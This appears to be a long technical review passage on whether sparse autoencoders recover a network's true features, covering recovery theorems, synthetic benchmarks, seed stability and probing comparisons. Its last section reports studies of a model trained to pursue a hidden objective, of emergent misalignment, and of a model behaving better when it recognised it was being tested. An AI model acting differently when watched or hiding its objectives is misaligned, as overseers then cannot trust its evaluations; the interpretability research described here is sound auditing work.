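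According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka autoencoders tend to score best or nearly best on sparse probing and on removing chosen concepts or spurious correlations. Their scores also stay high as the dictionary grows. But the same latents do not reliably reappear in different training runs or at different sparsity levels. In *SynthSAEBench*, these autoencoders recovered features better but had worse reconstruction.

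The inner dictionaries are also small, which causes hedging. The hedging study therefore gives each level's loss its own weight. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder weights and absorption subtracts some, so the right weighting can make the two errors cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, with five levels, the researchers gave each inner level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger level. The resulting autoencoder beat both standard and ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders on sparse probing and two other measures, and absorption stayed low. Heavier inner weights did better on a fourth measure, for reasons the researchers do not fully understand. They also show that one weight per level can't always balance the two errors for every parent and child.

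Tuning two errors until they cancel is useful engineering, but a derivation would start from how often features occur together. Suppose the parent is active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always with the parent. The frequency-based penalty that follows from the toy model's independence assumption averages 0.761 for the true latents and 0.699 for the absorbed ones, so it also favours absorption. A penalty based on the correct joint probabilities averages 0.687 for both. Assuming the right hierarchy therefore removes the reward for absorption but gives no reason to prefer the true latents. That reason has to come from something else, such as variation in the features' strengths or the Matryoshka requirement that general latents reconstruct the input on their own.

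*Priors in Time* (2025) points out that the standard loss adds a separate penalty for every token, which amounts to assuming that features occur independently from one token to the next and that about the same number are active throughout a text. The second assumption fits TopK better than designs that let this number vary. The paper proposes Temporal Feature Analyzers, which split each activation vector into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. Only the new part has to be sparse, so this design also weakens the premise that the whole vector is a sparse sum.

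*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports latents that are smoother and more consistent over a text than the baselines' latents. When the researchers joined unrelated passages, different latents became active at each boundary. Some latents kept firing into the next passage, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model retains context. But a design that favours steady latents could produce this carry-over by itself.

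All these designs make their assumptions easier to examine, and they are more theory-derived than the standard autoencoder only in that limited sense. The assumptions about hierarchy and persistence over time come from observations about language, not from superposition.

The theory's three premises do not specify whether features occur independently. The standard penalty nevertheless treats latents as independent, and absorption and hedging are strong evidence that this distorts the latents. The premise that every feature is a direction does, however, imply one direction per latent, and it has held up better than the discovery of the first circular features suggested. The clearest exceptions are circular features that a network needs for its calculations, as in clock arithmetic, where the network uses a plane instead of the single directions the original theory describes.

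## Testing recovery when the true features are known

A researcher who generates the features can make the theory's premises true and then check whether a sparse autoencoder finds those features. Conjecture ran a small test of this kind with its first artificial datasets, and the autoencoders found the features when the settings were good. Since 2025, researchers have proved recovery theorems about sparse autoencoders themselves and run larger and stricter tests.

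### Two recovery theorems

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the toy model's equation h = Wx and ask which autoencoder has the lowest reconstruction error. Their autoencoder is simpler than the standard one:

f = ReLU(Ah), ĥ = Aᵀf

The autoencoder has tied weights, no offsets and no sparsity penalty. It fully recovers the features if f equals x on every input, ignoring the order of the entries and any extra latents that stay at zero.

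The theorem assumes that there are at least as many latents as features and that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. Under these conditions, as features become extremely rare, the true directions (A = Wᵀ) minimise the error and the latents return the true values. As in the toy model, the ReLU removes all the interference when only one feature is active.

When features occur together, the latents can have the wrong values even if their directions are right, as can the toy model's readout. Two opposite features with strengths 1 and 0.8 are recovered as 0.2 and 0, and three features in the triangle with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 are recovered as 0.3, 0 and 0. Cui and colleagues call these effects feature shrinking and feature vanishing, and conclude that sparse autoencoders generally fail unless features are extremely rare. That conclusion depends on requiring exact values,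 and an analyst who only wanted the directions would count both examples as successes.

The condition on dot products limits the theorem to at most two features per dimension, because at most 2m directions in m dimensions can have no positive dot products with one another. The paper's own synthetic test puts 200 features into 20 dimensions, so a network that represented them all would break the condition.

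Leaving out the sparsity penalty causes a more serious problem. Suppose four features point right, left, up and down in a plane. Four latents along these directions reconstruct every vector exactly, but so do four latents along the diagonals. The diagonal latents are therefore a counterexample to Cui and colleagues' claim that the true dictionary is the only optimum when there are as many latents as features. A sparsity penalty would rule out the diagonals, because they need two active latents to reconstruct a single feature and the true dictionary needs one.

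The same omission undermines their claim that the true directions stay optimal for shapes like the triangle when features are active more often. If two of the triangle's features are both active at 1, latents along the true directions reconstruct only half of the two features' sum. Latents pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes would reconstruct the sum exactly.

The opposite pair also shows why reconstruction error is a poor measure of whether feature values are correct. The latents reconstruct the activation of 0.2 perfectly, yet both feature values are off by 0.8. To address this, Cui and colleagues weight the error in each dimension of the activation vector, giving smaller weights to dimensions that more features share. They use variance as a proxy because those dimensions are unknown in practice. On synthetic data, the weighting reduced the error in feature values when features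 were active often. On the language model Pythia-160M, it raised automated interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points. But the weighting cannot help with the opposite pair, because its reconstruction error is zero under any weights.

Cui and colleagues describe the lowest point of a loss, which training may not reach. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a training algorithm called bias adaptation recovers every feature under certain conditions. In their data, each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions with non-negative strengths, and there can be many more features than dimensions. The algorithm keeps adjusting each latent's offset so that the latent fires rarely but does not die. It uses no L1 penalty or TopK step.

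Training an autoencoder can therefore provably undo superposition, but the theorem does not cover the L1, TopK or JumpReLU autoencoders that most people train. The proof also applies to a simplified version of the algorithm and requires an autoencoder wide enough that some latents start in a good position. Chen and colleagues use an improved version, Group Bias Adaptation, on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They report that it matches the best trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity and learns more consistent latents across training runs than TopK. Their proof does not extend to this version.

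### Choosing a threshold and a baseline

Experiments need a looser standard than exact recovery. Researchers usually match each feature to the latent with the most similar direction and count the feature as recovered if the cosine similarity passes a threshold. The threshold must be high enough to exclude mixtures of features and chance matches.

| Threshold | How much of a second, perpendicular feature a passing latent can contain | Features that 128 random directions in 8 dimensions would match by chance |
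|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 75% as much as of the first | 71% |
| 0.90 | 48% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 14% | under 0.01% |

At the common threshold of 0.90, a latent can therefore contain almost half as much "French" as "dog" and still count as a dog latent. The last column ignores the sign of the similarity, as some studies do. Chance matches are much rarer in higher dimensions, so each experiment needs its own baseline.

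A latent can have exactly the right direction and still not fire at the right times. In feature absorption, for example, the "animal" latent can keep its direction but never fire on dogs. A good test therefore also compares when the latent fires with when the feature is present.

### The July 2026 audit

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests directions, firing and causal effects separately. Its toy network compresses 32 features, each active on 5% of inputs, into eight dimensions. The network drops the 10 least important features, so the paper measures recovery only among the other 22. The paper first compares autoencoders with 128 latents, averaging three training runs for each setting.

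| Autoencoder | L0 | Reconstruction error | Features recovered at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, strongest penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

On average, about one of the 22 features is active, so every setting allows too many active latents. As k rises from 4 to 13, the reconstruction error falls by a factor of more than 30, but recovery drops until it is no better than with random directions.

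The audit then retrained one autoencoder with k = 4 and one with k = 13, and ran three tests on each match:

- It presented the feature alone and recorded how often the matched latent fired.
- It set the latent to zero and compared the fall in the toy network's output for that feature with the average change in its other outputs.
- It took inputs without the feature, forced the latent on and measured how much the output for the feature rose.

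With k = 4, all 22 features passed the threshold. Switching off a matched latent typically changed the corresponding output about 134 times as much as the other outputs. But two matched latents, with cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never fired when their feature was present, so switching them off had no effect.

Both failures involve features that the toy network stores as opposites, as in W = [1, −1]. Features 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions, and the audit matched both to a single latent that points along feature 1. The latent fires for feature 1, but feature 8 gives it a negative input, which the encoder sets to zero. The match with feature 8 looks nearly perfect only because the audit ignores the sign of the similarity, which is −0.9997.

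Setting this latent to a negative value raises the output for feature 8, because subtracting a direction is the same as adding its opposite. The encoder never produces negative values, though, so an analyst could use the latent to steer feature 8 but not to detect it.

The audit's own results suggest that this failure is avoidable when features are stored as opposites, contrary to its claim that no autoencoder, however good, could avoid it. Features 2 and 4 are also opposites and shared a latent with k = 13, but with k = 4 each matched a latent that fired. These must be different latents, since a one-sided latent cannot fire for both features. Features 5 and 8 may also have latents of their own, each a slightly weaker match than a latent pointing the other way. The audit does not report whether they do, but matching by signed similarity would settle it.

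The abstract also overstates the problem when it describes up to 77% of recovered features as causally inert. That figure counts all the inert matches in an earlier run with k = 13, and only one of them passed the threshold. After retraining, 18 of 22 features passed and three of those were inert, all members of opposite pairs. The jump in recovery from 11% to 82% is also troubling, because the settings were nominally the same and the audit's only explanation is that training converged to different weights. With one run per setting, none of these rates is reliable, but the problem with signs follows from arithmetic and does not depend on them.

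### Larger benchmarks

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* is a harder test because it packs 16,384 features into 768 dimensions and gives the autoencoder only a quarter as many latents as features. About two thirds of the features belong to parent-child hierarchies. Every feature is a single direction by construction, so nonlinear features can't explain a failure. The authors keep the dictionary small because they expect that real dictionaries also have fewer latents than the network has features.

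None of the five designs tested recovered the features cleanly. When each latent was scored as a detector of its best-matching feature, the best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974. The small dictionary encourages latents to mix features, but the probes show that a linear readout for each common feature would have worked well. The autoencoders missed this solution because they had no labels and their training loss did not favour it.

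In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on the same data and paired each latent with a different feature. The average cosine similarity of the pairs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, compared with about 0.15 for random latents. An average of 0.79 could mean that every latent is 38 degrees off, or that three quarters of the latents are perfect and the rest are no better than chance. The second case would be much more useful to an analyst who could tell which latents were perfect. The average also leaves out unpaired features, so an autoencoder could score 1 and still miss 12,288 of the 16,384 features.

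The best setting for recovering the features' directions can also differ from the best setting for recovering when they fire. In most designs, the learned directions stayed similar to the true ones at large values of L0, while firing accuracy declined once L0 passed a clear optimum.

Chanin also used a perfect dictionary, with the true directions and exact feature values, to check the measures themselves. On a test of whether switching off latents removes a classifier's bias, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect dictionary, so this test can penalise correct features. Another test uses 16 latents to detect a single feature. Almost every autoencoder was over 99% accurate on it, however poor its directions, so it cannot distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

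A sparse autoencoder can also fail to recover the true features when its dictionary is the right size. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, and 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them at a threshold of 0.8, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features. When some features were much more common than others, BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Common features account for most of the variance, so researchers should report recovery separately for common and rare features.

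Some uses of sparse autoencoders do not require finding individual features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many features a network represents from how evenly activity is spread over the latents. In toy models, its measure of features per dimension correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. However, a correct count is much weaker evidence than recovering the features themselves. For example, if the four features pointing right, left, up and down are equally common, the correct latents and the diagonal ones both give a count of four.

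### Networks that play board games

Networks trained on board games are closer to language models because training determines how they represent the board, yet researchers still know the exact position. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Karvonen and colleagues examined a transformer trained on chess moves. The study used one score, called coverage, to measure how well single latents detect properties of the board, and another to measure how well the most precise latents reconstruct the whole position.

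| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best sparse autoencoders | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sparse autoencoders on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The autoencoders clearly recover some of what the network learned, but much less than linear probes do. Some high scores were misleading. In the first layer, the autoencoders seemed to reconstruct about half of the board, but the score fell from 0.52 to 0.01 when the team ignored pieces on their starting squares. A low score can also mislead, because the network may represent the board in different terms from those the researchers use, as the Othello network did with "mine" and "the opponent's".

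Sparse autoencoders can recover the true features when the theory's premises hold, but the premises do not guarantee it. TopK recovered every feature that the audit's toy network represented, provided that few latents were active. In Korznikov and colleagues' test with equally common features, TopK recovered nearly all of them, while two similar designs recovered almost none, although the premises held equally for all three. No design has yet recovered the features cleanly in *SynthSAEBench*, where features form hierarchies and outnumber the latents. If a sparse autoencoder fails on a language model, the autoencoder may therefore be at fault, even if superposition theory is right about the model.

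## Testing on trained language models

Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so researchers test predictions that should hold if a sparse autoencoder has found them. The autoencoder should do better on a trained network than on a random one, and its learned directions should do better than random directions. Autoencoders trained from different random seeds should find the same latents. The latents should also help people detect concepts in the model or change its behaviour.

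All four predictions have failed at least some tests. A failure could mean that superposition theory is wrong about language models, that the theory is right but sparse autoencoders are a poor way of applying it, or that the researchers used a measure that gives good and bad dictionaries similar scores.

### Random networks

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input, and others had random embeddings too. As a control, the team fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred.

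The team had a language model explain 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the explanations. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction quality was also often similar between the trained network and the random copies.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. With the new title, the researchers blame the measure instead. That seems right, because superposition theory does not predict that the method will fail on a random network. Random embeddings give each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens its own direction in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions. Exactly one token is present at each position, so this is already superposition with one active feature. Multiplying by a random matrix M preserves the superposition,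 because if h = Wx, then Mh = (MW)x, which has the same sparse x and new directions. In the team's toy experiments, random nonlinear layers also seemed to preserve sparse structure or add to it, but it remains open which effect matters in a transformer.

A latent that fires on a single token may therefore correctly describe a random network. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random copies. The autoencoders had found different kinds of latents in the trained and random models, but the explanation scores did not reflect this difference, probably because a latent for a single token is easy to explain.

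Bricken and colleagues, however, found a clear gap between trained and random networks with a one-layer transformer, and so did Karvonen and colleagues with a chess network. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, where useful concepts tend to be rare. They also saw a larger gap in the smallest Pythia models, perhaps partly because of dictionary size. They used 64 latents per dimension, which gives the smallest model 32,768 latents, fewer than the tokens in its vocabulary, and the largest 262,144, about five per token. With five latents per token, an autoencoder could describe a random network almost token by token.

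### Random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. One froze the decoder directions at their random initial values, and another did the same with the encoder weights. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

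| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing columns give sparse probing accuracy, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test checks whether swapping latent values can, for example, make the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

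Korznikov and colleagues say their baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The random decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing. Across two language models, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

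The baselines can also learn more than their names suggest. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point still has a component of 0.6 that can point anywhere perpendicular to it. A soft-frozen latent can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature of the network, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of 0.02. Freezing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent should fire, and probing and explanation scores depend only on that. So it is not very surprising that soft-frozen latents were nearly as easy to explain as fully trained ones (0.88 against 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5). The random encoder is the stricter test for these measures, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

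Even so, the random encoder scored 0.638 on one-latent probing. Among 73,728 random detectors, a few will do fairly well on almost any concept, so a moderately good probing score is little evidence of a learned feature. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained one. The baselines match the fully trained version there because no version can do the task.

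Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Their test on artificial data gives more reason to doubt the autoencoders themselves, which had the right L0 and number of latents. When features differed in frequency, the best of the four designs, TopK, recovered only 43% of them, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

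Training details also seem to matter. On *SynthSAEBench*, the team found that TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best on the same benchmark. A researcher who gets a poor result from one of these designs on a language model can't easily tell whether the design or the training recipe is to blame, and has even less basis for blaming the theory.

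### Different seeds

If a network has one correct dictionary and training finds it, the random seed should not matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between its encoder weights and between its decoder directions.

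Only 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The matching method does not seem to explain why some latents are unshared. Taking each latent's nearest neighbour gives almost the same result, and the threshold is lenient, since directions 45 degrees apart still count as a match. The unshared latents were not all junk. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

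This is a fair description of current dictionaries, but it does not rule out a true list. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local optima, and they found that L1 autoencoders agree much more than TopK ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the disagreement on a larger scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Their main experiment used 96 TopK autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2. They call a latent stable if a similar decoder direction appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%.

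| Autoencoder | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

All three designs describe the same layer, so much of the disagreement must come from the autoencoder rather than the network. Longer training reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable. The most consistent design is not necessarily the most accurate, since TopK was the least consistent of the three but recovered the most features from Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

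The unstable latents also matter less than one would expect from their number. On average they fire less than half as often as stable ones, which fits Peng and colleagues' theorem about rare features. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable ones did, even with four times as many removed.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. They built artificial data with 80 features in unrelated directions and 20 features confined to a single plane. Nearly every run found the 80, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A version of the theory that allows multi-dimensional features could accommodate this. GPT-2 resembles the artificial data only loosely, because its unstable latents effectively occupy 59 to 65% of the dimensions,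 which is far more than a plane and closer to the roughly 80% that its stable latents occupy. They do not claim that their mechanism explains every unstable latent.

Seed agreement separates trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, while explanation scores could still be high. This is good evidence that autoencoders pick up structure that training put into the network. It also complicates the simple view that a random network is a collection of token directions, since the directions of common tokens should then reappear in every run. But there were only 16,384 latents for about 50,000 tokens, so each run may have grouped the tokens differently.

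### Detecting known concepts

If latents are the network's own features, one might expect them to make good detectors. The obvious baseline is a linear probe. A ReLU latent is itself a linear readout with a threshold, so with enough labelled examples the best probe is at least as good as any single latent. Latents can help only if labels are scarce or unreliable, or if the text changes between training and use.

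*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested these conditions by giving the classifiers few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Sparse autoencoders did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. Sparse autoencoders also looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers then got similar results with simpler methods.

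In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results of its own and announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. The announcement carried some weight because the team had developed the gated and JumpReLU designs and released Gemma Scope. The team tested whether probes could detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes using a small set of autoencoder latents could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where true features should have been most helpful.

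The ordinary probe's success supports the linear representation hypothesis, because it shows that a single direction tracks harmful intent across different kinds of prompt. The theory is therefore not the most likely cause of the gap. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed about half of it, which suggests that the training data was one cause. The rest could come from information that the reconstruction loses, or from a dictionary that splits harmful intent into many narrow latents. The measure is harder to blame this time, because people actually want to detect harmful prompts.

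Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *AxBench* (2025). Simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders both at detecting concepts and at steering, which means changing a model's output, for example by editing its activations. Prompting steered best, but it does not use feature directions, so its success is not evidence about whether the network has them.

Sparse autoencoders also have problems on tests closer to the method's original purpose. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) examined words with several meanings, such as "space" in "outer space" and "the space between his teeth". It compared the most active latent for a word across pairs of sentences, half of which used the word in the same sense in both sentences. Plain ReLU autoencoders had the best F1 score, followed by JumpReLU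 and then TopK, although JumpReLU and TopK reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity.

This is further evidence that reconstruction-sparsity curves are a poor guide to what the latents mean. But the new measure is also flawed because it uses only the strongest latent. A network could have one feature for the word "space" and another for the topic, and a correct dictionary would often show the same top latent for both senses. An autoencoder whose top latent never changed would still get an F1 score of 0.67.

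### Screening out chance correlations

A search through tens of thousands of latents for a concept will find some that correlate with it by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that creates an artificial copy of each latent. The copy has the same correlations with the other latents but no extra information about the label. A classifier then receives the latents and their copies. An irrelevant latent is as likely to get a smaller weight than its copy as a larger one, so the number of copies that outweigh their latents by some margin estimates how many latents outweigh their copies by that margin through luck.

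Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M on film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The method selected 129 latents, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average. The selection rule counts the copies that outscored their latents by the margin required for selection, adds one, and divides by 129. The result must be at most 10%, so there were at most 11 such copies.

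Enkhbayar asks in the title which features are real, and describes the other 75% of latents as noise or spurious correlations. The method can't answer that question or support that description. A latent for French text may match a true feature but fail the test because it has nothing to do with whether a reviewer liked the film. A latent that mixes several features, or even points in a random direction, can pass if it carries information about sentiment. The guarantee also depends on knowing how the latents' values are distributed. Enkhbayar approximates them with a Gaussian distribution, which is a poor fit for values that are often exactly zero. Knockoffs may still be a sensible precaution in probing studies, but they don't help to tell whether a fault lies in the theory or the autoencoder.

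### Discovering concepts and auditing models

The best reply to the negative results on probing is that they test sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue this in their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A linear probe requires someone to name a concept and label examples of it, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels and produces a list of candidate concepts, which researchers can then check by other means.

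OpenAI researchers used the method this way in *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) to study why training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They compared the activity of latents before and after this training and found one associated with toxic characters. Strengthening or weakening that latent changed how often the model misbehaved.

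Anthropic has used sparse autoencoders in audits. In one 2025 experiment, it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour, so it is hard to say how much the autoencoders contributed. Later that year, the company examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. Some of the latents that became more active during the later stages of training were related to fake or suspicious content. Suppressing representations of this kind made the model behave worse in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

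Interventions like these are stronger evidence than a probing score. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature, and require an intervention with a measured change in behaviour for claims near the top. But a latent that mixes two of the network's features, and so matches neither, can still lead an auditor to the right conversations, and editing it can change the model's behaviour. To show that the learned directions were essential, auditors would have to repeat the search with a frozen decoder, or with a simpler method such as clustering the activations, and find less.
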